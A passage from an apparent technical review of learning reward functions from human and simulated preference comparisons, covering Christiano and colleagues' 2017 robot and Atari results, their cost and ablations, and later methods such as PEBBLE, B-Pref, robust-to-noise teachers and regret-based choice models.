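One of the paper's NIPS reviewers found the shaping explanation unsatisfying and thought that comparisons derived from the true reward should do strictly worse than the reward itself (NIPS, 2017). That seems too strong, since an agent can learn faster from a less exact signal if it arrives earlier. But another reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and the paper doesn't report this, so the shaping explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the close match on the robot tasks also partly reflects how slowly agents learn from the benchmark's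 own reward.

On Ant, a four-legged robot, agents trained on human answers clearly outperformed those trained on simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The true reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The advantage therefore seems to have come from a rule that the researchers wrote and the contractors applied.

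The Ant result and every result with human teachers come from single runs, while the other robot results average five runs. A single run can involve a lot of luck. Rahtz (2018), who spent eight months reimplementing the method, reports in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* that in the simplest test, moving a dot to the middle of a square, settings that had worked once succeeded in only one of three reruns. One good run is enough to show that contractors' answers can train an agent, but a moderate gap between the human and simulated results on any one task could easily be due to chance.

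### Results on the games

The Atari games were harder than the simulated robot tasks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by an overlapping team, lists the 2017 scores with a simulated teacher for six of the seven games. The last column of the table gives Christiano and colleagues' own comparison with training on the true score.

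| Game | Score, 3,300 simulated answers | Score, 5,500 simulated answers | Compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | matched or came close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | matched or came close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | came near, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | came near, but learned more slowly |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | never matched it |
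| Space Invaders | not listed | not listed | never matched it, but often passed the first level |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | both had difficulty learning |

Christiano and colleagues also mention a Breakout score of 50 "with enough labels", which doesn't appear in the later list.

On most games, the contractors' 5,500 answers trained agents about as well as 5,500 simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. The contractors made mistakes, several of them worked on the same run and may have judged differently, and they worked at uneven speeds, so many answers could come from one narrow stage of the agent's training.

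Human feedback helped most in Enduro, a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random rarely passes anyone, so it learns little from the score. Feedback from the simulated teacher was based on the same score and had the same problem. The contractors, however, tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could improve before it was able to overtake. It ended up well ahead of the agent trained on the true score, and Leike and colleagues called the result superhuman.

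The comparison makes the human teachers look somewhat better than they were, because A2C, which trained the Atari agents, is poor at Enduro. Christiano and colleagues say that the human-taught agent did about as well as DQN, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, does on the game. When Ibarz and colleagues combined DQN with 6,800 simulated answers, they scored about 1,600, while the 2017 setup had scored zero. So the simulated answers were good enough to teach the game to an agent that explored better.

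Human shaping can also hurt performance. Ibarz and colleagues tested nine games using contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, starting each agent from an expert's demonstrations. Human answers beat simulated ones only on BeamRider and were clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the teacher cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. The 2017 instructions for Breakout also listed hitting the ball first.

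Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks, and each landing changes a block's colour. With human teachers, the agent never learned to clear the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. Ibarz and colleagues found that over 25 steps, the human answers did not reflect differences as small as whether the agent had changed one block or two, while the simulated answers did. Over 1,000 steps, the reward learned from people matched the game's score well.

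In the 2018 runs, Qbert was not among the games where human answers did clearly worse. Those agents had demonstrations, so they could already play a little. This suggests that coarse judgments do the most damage early on, when two clips differ by only one tile.

Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" on a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout. That is fair for Qbert with human teachers but too harsh otherwise, since in the paper the Breakout agent improved a good deal and the Qbert agent did well with simulated answers.

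### What it cost

In the longer version of their paper, posted online, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of one Atari run. A rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card cost about $700 a month, and training took about a day, so the computing came to about $25. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, which costs $36 at the US minimum wage. They argue that because the two costs are already close, reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

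The labour figure is probably a bit low. Five hours for 5,000 answers allows 3.6 seconds per answer with no breaks. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 answers an hour, a rate at which the work would take 6.7 hours and cost about $48. The estimate also covers only one successful run, and leaves out writing the instructions, organising the contractors and repeating failed runs. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing alone, much of it on debugging and repeated runs.

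The estimate is also for tasks that are easy to judge. According to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), cooking a meal or sending emails would need more human feedback, which could be expensive. In the same article, Dario Amodei, one of the paper's co-authors, said the results were limited to very simple environments at that point. He suggested richer kinds of feedback, such as language, or letting people point to the part of the screen that shows good behaviour.

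### Backflips, one leg and level traffic

The results so far concern goals that a program could already score. Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours that had no benchmark reward, using the same settings.

In the best-known experiment, the one-legged Hopper learned from 900 comparisons to consistently do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. According to OpenAI, this took less than an hour of the teacher's time, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of experience in a simulation that ran much faster than real time.

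For comparison, OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. In simplified notation, their formula is

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,v + 0.05\,s),$$

where $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the robot's height, $v$ is larger when the motors push the joints the way they are already moving, and $s$ is the speed of sliding backwards. The formula worked, but the researchers thought its backflip was a lot less elegant than the one taught by comparison.

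This evidence is weaker than it may look, because it covers one behaviour and the people who judged its elegance had built the system. Christiano and colleagues also write that it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function for their new behaviours, yet their colleagues wrote one for the backflip in an afternoon, and using comparisons instead saved only about an hour.

The reduction in expertise is more impressive. Anyone who knows what a backflip looks like can answer the comparisons, but writing that formula requires knowing which numbers in the robot's observation represent rotation and joint speed, and having some idea of how to weigh them against each other.

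Cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg, also in under an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them. It stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background confused it. Rahtz's reimplementation of the method also used human comparisons to train an Enduro agent to stay alongside other cars, so at least this result does not depend on the original code.

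The Enduro goal is a good test because it conflicts with the game's score. An agent that had learned the usual objective would have tried to pass the other cars.

### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, removing or replacing one part of the method at a time to see what each part contributed. With small exceptions, these tests used 700 simulated answers per robot task and 5,500 per game.

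Collecting all the comparisons at the start, before the agent's behaviour had changed, did the most obvious harm, including Pong rallies that never ended.

Single frames also worked much worse than clips, and would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. The researchers tested single frames only on the robots, because the Atari reward model already takes four consecutive frames as input.

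In another test, the simulated teacher scored each clip with its true total reward instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because reward sizes vary a lot, which makes the numbers hard to fit. On Atari, the researchers clipped the rewards, so the model in effect had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative. Scores and comparisons then gave quite different results in individual games, but neither was consistently better.

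This test does not settle whether people should compare clips or score them, because a program can report an exact total and a person cannot. Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly because people compared more consistently than they scored, especially on the robot tasks and the new behaviours, but they report no experiment that measured this.

Random pairs of clips sometimes worked better than pairs chosen because the predictors disagreed about them. Ibarz and colleagues found no gain from choosing pairs by disagreement, and it slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it. They also trained a single predictor instead of a group.

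In the 2017 paper, the version with one predictor also chose its questions at random, so it changed two things at once. Another version kept dropout but removed the penalty on large weights. Christiano and colleagues plotted the results for both versions but did not discuss them in the text, and it is hard to argue from the paper that either the multiple predictors or the weight penalty is essential.

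None of the ablations removed the 10 percent allowance for careless answers. Tests with a simulated teacher that never makes mistakes could not have shown whether the allowance helps. Ibarz and colleagues later found that their human teachers made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of answers, so some allowance seems reasonable.

### How far the teachers were non-experts

The contractors were unfamiliar with the tasks and the algorithm, so they were non-experts in the ordinary sense. But they did not have to work out what good behaviour was, because they received quite detailed instructions, which are in the paper's appendix.

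For Hopper and Walker, contractors had to look first at whether the robot's centre moved to the right. Moving left was worse than standing still, and if two robots were about level, the higher one was better. The instructions also explained which joint counted as the centre. For the double pendulum, contractors were told that a clip where the poles are high for a while and low for a while is worse than one where they stay at an intermediate distance from the target throughout. Few people would infer that rule from the videos, but it follows from a reward that penalises the square of the distance, since being 0 away for half the clip and 2 away for the other half incurs twice the penalty of being 1 away all the time.

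For the Atari games, the researchers asked contractors to play for five minutes before judging clips, because short clips often don't make clear what a game is about. They also provided a list of good and bad events for each game, some marked "very bad", such as getting shot in BeamRider or running into enemies in Qbert. If a clip began after the player had died, contractors could treat it as average play.

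This setup makes sense for testing whether the algorithm can recover a known reward from human answers, but it makes the experiments a weaker test of whether non-experts can teach a goal. People who understood the benchmarks had already turned each goal into a short checklist, which the contractors applied to video clips. A person who wants a robot to clean a table has no such checklist, and would have to decide whether a fast wipe that misses a corner is better than a slow, thorough one.

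One author answered the comparisons for Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, so contractors labelled the other six robot tasks and the seven games. The authors gave the feedback for all three new behaviours. The contractors' instructions include an entry for keeping level with traffic in Enduro, so the researchers may have intended or tried to use contractors for that behaviour, but the paper attributes the feedback to the authors.

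Leike and colleagues described this differently in DeepMind's announcement, claiming that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was enough to teach "entirely new complex behaviours", such as a backflip. But one or more of the researchers taught the backflip. The time is also doubtful, since giving 900 answers in 30 minutes would leave two seconds for each, and the contractors averaged three to five. Thirty minutes is about right for a fast contractor on one of the benchmark robot tasks, where the goal was to move right or stay upright.

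The conference version of the paper is inconsistent about who gave the feedback for the backflip and for driving with the flow of traffic. In the introduction, Christiano and colleagues write that feedback from a non-expert was enough for both, but a few pages later they write that they gave it themselves. They are more careful in the introduction to the longer version, where they credit non-experts only with the feedback for most of the original benchmark tasks.

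The effect of the written criteria is hard to judge because no group of contractors worked without them. Later evidence suggests that such guidance can change the result a good deal. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025; RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) describes an experiment that trained some people to judge clips by partial return and others by regret, with a control group. Each person answered 50 comparisons. When the algorithm also used the regret model, reward functions learned from the regret-trained group led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control group. Training people to judge by partial return, the model behind the 2017 method, gave comparatively poor results when the algorithm used that same model.

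## Experiments with simulated teachers

Most researchers who built on the 2017 method tested their improvements with a program instead of a human teacher. The program usually picks the clip that earns more true reward, as the 2017 simulated teacher did. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with anyone other than their own authors.

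Researchers use simulated teachers partly to save human labour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) has a program compare every pair among as many as 324 trajectories. Its appendix justifies this by "scalability and reproducibility". The largest set requires 52,326 comparisons, which would take people 44 to 73 hours at the 2017 contractors' pace. The program finishes at once, and another laboratory can rerun it and get the same answers.

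Simulated teachers also make it easier to measure how well an agent has learned. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref* that nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head, so an agent taught by a person can't be graded exactly. When the teacher is a program, the true reward defines good behaviour, and researchers can plot the agent's score against the feedback budget, the number of comparisons the method may ask for. Such plots need many answers. Testing budgets of 1,400, 700 and 400 comparisons, with ten runs at each, takes 25,000 answers for one method on one task.

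### PEBBLE

Those three budgets come from *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), whose method became the basis for much of the later work. It keeps the 2017 reward model and the Bradley–Terry formula, but changes what the agent does before the first question and how it uses old experience.

For the first 10,000 steps nobody gives any feedback. The agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike the ones it has already visited:

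$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state among all those in its memory. A robot lying in its usual heap is close to many stored states and earns little. If it gets a leg underneath itself for the first time, it is far from nearly all of them and earns more. When the teacher arrives, the clips already show varied and fairly coherent movement, so the first answers carry more information than answers about random twitching would.

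The agent then learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores its experience and trains on it repeatedly. Stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recomputes all of them after each update. If the 300th answer teaches the reward model that dragging a leg is bad, PEBBLE lowers the reward for every stored step in which the robot dragged its leg, including steps from long before the question. The 2017 agents discarded such experience and had to collect more to benefit from the answer. Lee and colleagues argue that an agent that needs less experience also needs fewer comparisons, because the teacher has less behaviour to keep up with.

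The PEBBLE paper tested its method on three simulated-robot locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. The paper's version of the 2017 method, which used PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 comparisons. Part of PEBBLE's advantage came from its exploration phase rather than from stored experience, since adding that phase to the 2017 method improved it on two of the three tasks. On the hardest task, a four-legged walker, recomputing the old rewards gave a large improvement, and exploration added more.

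PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like opening doors and pressing buttons. Lee and colleagues describe this as a step towards anyone, "non-experts included", being able to teach robots. That is hard to accept given the number of comparisons used, all of which were answered by a program. Four of the tasks used between 2,500 and 10,000 comparisons, while opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole used 25,000 or 50,000. A person would need 42 to 69 hours to answer 50,000 at the 2017 pace.

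The researchers taught a few behaviours themselves instead of using a simulated teacher. They taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas the 2017 team had used 900. They also taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200 comparisons.

### Teachers with faults

A teacher that never makes mistakes is easy to learn from, so B-Pref provides six simulated teachers, five of which have one fault or habit each.

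| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the larger total reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both clips earn too little |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives the later steps of a clip more weight |

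The Myopic teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65 percent of the weight and the first step almost none. The thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the agent improves. If an agent earns 400 points in a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step clip earns 20. The threshold is a tenth of that, so the Equal teacher would call a tie whenever two clips differ by less than 2 points.

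Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and a PPO version of the 2017 method on two locomotion and two Meta-World tasks, with budgets of 500 to 2,000 comparisons for locomotion and up to 20,000 for manipulation. They gave both methods the exploration phase, but PEBBLE still did better on most tasks, with the largest gains on manipulation, so reusing experience evidently helps by itself.

Both methods coped with teachers who skipped questions or declared ties. On the four-legged walker, these teachers were more useful than Oracle, which always picks one of the two clips. Both methods often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. The Stoc result is more troubling, because Stoc follows exactly the formula that the reward model assumes. Its errors presumably did damage because there were too few answers for them to average out.

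Lee and colleagues also tried a remedy that they attribute to the 2017 paper, replacing each answer of 1 or 0 with 0.95 or 0.05, and found that it barely helped against the Mistake teacher. The allowance for slips that Christiano and colleagues describe instead adjusts the model's prediction and leaves the answer unchanged. In the earlier example of a person who picks a clip whose predicted total is 8 points lower, the 2017 allowance removes almost all of the wrong answer's effect on the rewards, while Lee and colleagues' remedy leaves 95 percent of it. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether the 2017 allowance works.

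### Which questions to ask

B-Pref compared several ways of choosing pairs of clips. One picks pairs on which the three predictors disagree, as in 2017, and another, which PEBBLE uses, picks pairs where the predicted probability is closest to a half. On the four-legged walker, both beat random choice. Picking pairs to cover as many different kinds of behaviour as possible did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. On the simpler locomotion tasks, PEBBLE's tests found no gain from any of these methods, which fits the mixed results of 2017 and 2018.

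The Equal teacher called more ties when the rules favoured questions with a predicted preference near a half, since many of these show two equally good clips. The agents still ended up with higher scores, presumably because ties also inform the reward model.

The timing of the questions made little difference. Lee and colleagues tried asking more at the start, as in the 2017 work, more towards the end, and the same number throughout. Neither uneven schedule gave a big gain.

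These rules suit a program better than a person, because a program can easily judge clips that are nearly alike, whereas Akrour and colleagues had already found that pairs that are hard to tell apart produce more mistakes. *SENIOR* (2025) instead looks for pairs in which the robot's motion clearly differs, so that a person can judge them easily. It combines this with exploration guided by the teacher's preferences, and needed less feedback than competing methods on simulated manipulation tasks.

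### Labelling bad behaviour for free

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, observe that most later methods keep the 2017 framework and add ways to reduce the number of comparisons or improve policy learning. RUNE, SURF and MRN, all built on PEBBLE, are typical. RUNE gives the agent a bonus for going where the reward predictors disagree. SURF uses the reward model's very confident predictions as labels for some comparisons, and crops clips to make extra training examples. MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates fit the teacher's answers.

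Muslimani and Taylor's method, sub-optimal data pre-training, works alongside any of them. It rests on the fact that bad behaviour is easy to come by and nobody needs to be asked about it. The steps are:

1. Let a random policy act for 50,000 steps.
2. Label every step with the lowest reward the task can give, which is zero in these tasks, and train the reward model to predict that.
3. Put the same data in the agent's memory, and let the agent act and learn for a while.
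4. Start asking the teacher to compare clips, drawn only from the new behaviour.

The labels are slightly wrong because a random policy sometimes does something useful, but its true rewards in these locomotion tasks are close to zero. The program also recomputes these labels later, along with all the others. Step 3 keeps the teacher from using answers on behaviour that the model already rates as poor.

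They added this to PEBBLE, RUNE, SURF and MRN on four locomotion and five Meta-World tasks, which makes 36 experiments, with five runs of each version. It significantly improved either the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of them. Because each experiment had two chances to pass a 5 percent threshold, luck might explain two to four of these improvements, but it could hardly explain all 23. The table shows final success rates, in percent, for two of the harder tasks.

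| Base method | Hammering, 7,500 comparisons: alone | Hammering: with pre-training | Opening a drawer, 1,000 comparisons: alone | Opening a drawer: with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 10 | 66 | 4 | 36 |
| RUNE | 4 | 68 | 0 | 66 |
| SURF | 0 | 36 | 20 | 80 |
| MRN | 4 | 46 | 20 | 56 |

The methods in the "alone" columns had the same random data to learn from, so the gain comes from the labels and the way the agent uses them. All the differences are significant except MRN's on the drawer. The budget for the drawer is at most a 25th of PEBBLE's in 2021, but these clips lasted 50 steps and the 2021 clips lasted 10, so the amount of behaviour the teacher judged fell only about fivefold.

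Muslimani and Taylor report no case of significant harm. With five runs, though, even a large drop may not count as significant. On the door-locking task, for example, RUNE's success rate fell from 62 to 40 percent. The method also depends on the data being bad, and it failed when they labelled a fully trained agent's data as worthless. But the data can come from a different task. Partly trained agents that had learned to open a drawer supplied useful bad examples for opening a door.

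### Learning from recordings

Much recent work learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour instead of a live agent. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give two practical reasons for this. Live training needs users to be involved throughout, and an agent that is still exploring may endanger people or equipment. Simulated teachers are still the standard source of answers. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) builds its sets of 2,000 comparisons from the true reward, with a threshold for ties, and separately tests the effect of some answers being wrong. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also uses 2,000 comparisons for each of three Meta-World training tasks, and its simulated teacher gives a reason with each answer.

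The best of these methods, such as PAWS, do well with a few hundred comparisons. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with a simulated teacher, its results were 84 percent for opening a door and 71 percent for opening a drawer.

The recordings contribute to the agent's success, as the PAWS tests showed, but they don't guarantee it. Taranovic and colleagues also tested DPPO, an earlier method that trains the policy without a reward model, and its success rate averaged about 13 percent with 50 comparisons and 14 percent with 500. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. The PAWS tests, for example, use a modified version of Meta-World that tells the agent where the target is and moves both the target and the robot's starting position between attempts.

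### Unreliable and adversarial teachers

B-Pref's finding about wrong answers led to methods designed to tolerate them. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models at once. Each model selects the comparisons it fits easily, which are assumed to be probably correct, and passes them to another model to learn from. The method reached success rates of up to 90 percent on robotic manipulation with 40 percent of the answers wrong.

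At a 40 percent error rate, an answer carries at most 0.03 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for an answer that is always right. The method gets some of the missing information from one to three expert demonstrations. These require somebody who can perform the task, a requirement that comparisons were meant to remove.

A different approach changes the loss so that no single answer can pull very hard. Muslimani, Du and colleagues score a reward model by

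$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\big],$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the predicted totals for the two trajectories, $y$ is 1 or −1 depending on which one the teacher chose, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. However wrong the answer, its loss cannot exceed 2. They prove that for very large $\alpha$ the best reward model stays the same when some answers are wrong, provided that the chance of a wrong answer is below one half for every pair. In tests on Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper, reward models trained this way matched or beat those trained with the usual loss.

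Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, look at several teachers, one of whom may answer backwards every time. A program that merely filters out doubtful answers throws this teacher's answers away. But a teacher who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, if the program knows to reverse the answers. Their method gives each teacher $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and multiplies the difference in predicted reward by it:

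$$P_k[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (S_1 - S_2)}}.$$

With a difference of 0.7 and a trust of 1, the formula gives 0.668. With a trust of 0 it gives one half, whatever the clips show, so the answer has no effect on the reward model. With a trust of −1 it gives 0.332, so the program predicts that this teacher will probably pick the worse clip. The program learns the trust values together with the rewards. A teacher's trust value falls if they often disagree with the current reward model, and it drops below zero if they disagree consistently.

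The new method was added to PEBBLE and tested with four simulated teachers, one of which always preferred the worse clip. Each teacher compared different pairs of clips, so the program could never ask all four the same question. On the Meta-World task of sweeping an object into a hole, the new method reached a success rate of about 85 percent. RIME, which filters out suspect answers, reached about half that, and plain PEBBLE stayed near zero. SAC trained on the true reward reached 100 percent. When that teacher answered at random instead, all the methods learned something and the gap between them narrowed.

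A test on a walking robot varied the total number of comparisons from five teachers between 500 and 5,000. With mostly reliable teachers, scores had largely levelled off by 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons. At 500 comparisons, the robot scored 263 with two reliable and three random teachers, and 533 when a backwards teacher replaced one of the random ones.

The method cannot tell from the answers alone which teachers are backwards, because reversing every reward and every trust value leaves its predictions of those answers unchanged. It therefore starts with all predicted rewards at zero and all teachers equally trusted, so that the majority decides the direction of the first update. In a simplified test without an agent, this found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable teachers and one backwards one, and in none of 200 runs with one reliable teacher and three backwards ones.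 Starting from large random rewards instead lowered the success rate with three reliable teachers to 36 percent.

It is unclear how many real teachers resemble the backwards simulated teacher. Someone who has mixed up the two answer keys would, but someone who judges one kind of behaviour well and another carelessly would not. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that a single trust value per person can't represent the second case.

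### The teacher and the examiner use the same score

In nearly all of these experiments, the simulated teacher compares clips using the same score that researchers later use to grade the agent. A good result shows that the method can recover a known reward function from a limited number of comparisons well enough to train on. Even a perfect result would not show whether people would give such answers.

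A simulated teacher also has information that a person watching a video does not. It reads exact positions, speeds and distances, so it can separate two clips that are almost identical. In the Meta-World tests it usually reads a dense reward that engineers wrote. When it prefers the clip in which the gripper gets closer to the drawer handle, its preference reflects the engineers' idea of how to open a drawer. Lee and colleagues deliberately chose dense rewards for B-Pref because sparse ones raise extra difficulties with exploration. The tests are therefore presented as avoiding reward engineering, but the teacher's preferences come from a reward that engineers had already designed.

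B-Pref's simulated teachers all judge clips by the same reward function. They make random mistakes or give too much weight to the end of a clip, but none of them judges by a different goal, as the contractors did when they cared more about hitting the ball in Pong than about scoring. The reward function can also be wrong. In the PEBBLE paper, agents trained on the benchmark's own reward for walking got the maximum score while using only one leg. The researchers, acting as teachers, needed 200 comparisons to get a natural walk on two legs. A simulated teacher using the benchmark's reward would not have marked down the one-legged walk.

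Tests of choice models have the same problem. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the regret model beat partial return at every dataset size when a program generated the answers, but each model learned from answers generated according to its own assumptions.

Researchers also use the true reward to choose settings. The B-Pref team tuned every algorithm separately for each task. Muslimani and Taylor tried two versions of the reward model's output layer and kept whichever gave the better final performance. A person teaching a robot to clean a table has no true reward for comparing two versions, and would have to give a new set of answers to train each one and then judge the trained robots by eye.

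Some recent work uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, as a teacher that never sees the true reward. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) has such a model label Meta-World behaviour, and in its pairwise baselines the model compares two single frames. The teacher's answers therefore don't come from the reward used to grade the agent, though they still don't come from a person. Some pairs are too hard for vision-language models to judge, so *SPEAR* (2026) trains a predictor of which pairs the model can answer, and the program asks only about pairs that are both answerable and informative.

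## Studies with recruited people

The survey by Muslimani and Taylor shows that little of the evidence comes from non-experts. It covers 45 studies of learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024, excluding preprints, purely theoretical papers and work on language models. Twenty-two of these recruited people other than their authors. Nine of the 22 (41 percent) included non-experts, and none gave enough detail to tell what kind of people had taken part. Most groups were small, with a median of 19 people and a range of 4 to 143 across the 18 studies that reported a number.

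One 2023 paper appears twice in the list, apparently by mistake, once with 40 recruited people and once with none, so the share of studies that recruited anyone may be exactly half rather than just under half. The number that did so, nine, is more important than the share, because only those studies bear directly on the claim that non-experts can teach. Even *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022), which is about learning from specialised feedback, is listed as having recruited no one.

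Studies with people can also test the choice model, the assumed rule by which a teacher compares two clips.

### Two ways to judge a clip

The 2017 formula assumes that people judge a clip by its partial return. In 2022 Knox's group proposed regret, the loss from not acting as well as possible, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

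$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that the agent could still collect from state $s$. The first term is the best total available when the clip starts. The bracket is the best total still available when it ends, counting what the agent collected on the way.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor five squares from a goal. It loses 1 point for each step, and the task ends when it reaches the goal, so the best possible total from the start is −5. One clip shows the agent taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away.

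| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected in the clip (partial return) | −2 | −2 |
| Squares left to the goal | 3 | 7 |
| Best total still possible, including the clip | −5 | −9 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the 2017 formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. If regret replaces partial return, the formula predicts that 98 percent of answers will favour the first clip. Most readers will probably find the second prediction more plausible.

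A clip can also end before the reward reflects the consequences of the behaviour. Knox's group compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends just before the crash, with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip, because only the second car has lost points. Regret favours the second, because the first car can no longer avoid the crash.

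Partial return and regret also differ when chance affects the outcome. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return. Regret uses the average result of each action, not the result that happened to follow, so buying the ticket counts as a mistake even if it wins. Knox's group suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

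Judging by regret complicates the claim about non-experts, because the teacher has to recognise good decisions, and Knox's group concede that teachers with less expertise will be less able to do so. Anyone can see that a car has hit a wall, but it takes a chess player to see that a move has thrown away a winning position.

### How crowdworkers judged a delivery van

Knox's group tested the two models on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The clips showed a van moving on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either event ended the trip. Each move lost 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while a coin on the square added 1 point and a roadblock took 1 away. The coins never ran out, so a van could move back and forth between two neighbouring coins without losing points or making progress.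 Partial return is higher for this than for three steps along the road towards the destination.

The researchers, not the workers, decided what the van should do, and the instructions explained the rewards as money gained and lost. The workers drove the van on practice maps, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers designed the grid so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would be hard to work out. This resembles many real tasks reasonably well, but it puts the regret model at a disadvantage.

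The researchers recruited 143 people, who had to have completed at least 100 earlier jobs on the site with an approval rating of 99 percent. They removed 58 for low scores on a quiz about the task, and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. That left 50 people, who gave 1,812 answers. The filter is reasonable for finding out how attentive people who understand a task choose between clips. But it makes the data much less useful as evidence about non-experts in general, because it excluded nearly two thirds of the recruits, and with them the careless answers that a working system would have to cope with.

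To compare the models, the researchers gave each one the task's real rewards and measured how well it predicted the answers, using the same cross-entropy loss that trains the reward model. A model that always predicted fifty-fifty had a loss of 0.69. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret 0.57. These figures are easier to read as probabilities. On a typical answer, the fifty-fifty model gave a probability of 50 percent to what the person chose, partial return about 54 percent, and regret about 57 percent. Regret is the better description, but neither predicts individual answers at all well. (Some of the shortfall comes from ties, on which no model can have a loss below 0.69.)

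A second test supports the same conclusion. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people's preferences still depended on where the van started and ended up, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. So people consider more than the rewards inside the clip, whatever exact formula they follow.

The choice of clips probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. In the first round of data collection, the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but they would presumably agree more often on randomly drawn pairs.

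With only the first round of 1,437 answers, the partial return model always produced a policy worse than random driving, while the regret model always produced one close to the best possible. The researchers then collected 375 more answers on pairs chosen solely to repair the partial return model's failures. When trained on about 180 or more answers from both rounds, the two models did about equally well. Both always reached at least 90 percent of the best possible improvement over random driving, with the regret model usually slightly ahead. With about 20 to 90 answers, the regret model reached that level more often.

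This is good evidence that people don't simply add up rewards, but it comes from one small grid, with a reward made of six known features. Learning by regret also requires estimating the best possible behaviour under each new version of the reward model, which takes a lot of computation. In the grid, the researchers could approximate this behaviour from a set of policies prepared in advance, but they acknowledge that such a set may be difficult to find in complex tasks.

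### Mistaking regret for reward

If people judge by regret, almost every system based on the 2017 method has used the wrong formula, so it is odd that these systems work. Knox and colleagues offer an explanation, which the corridor example illustrates.

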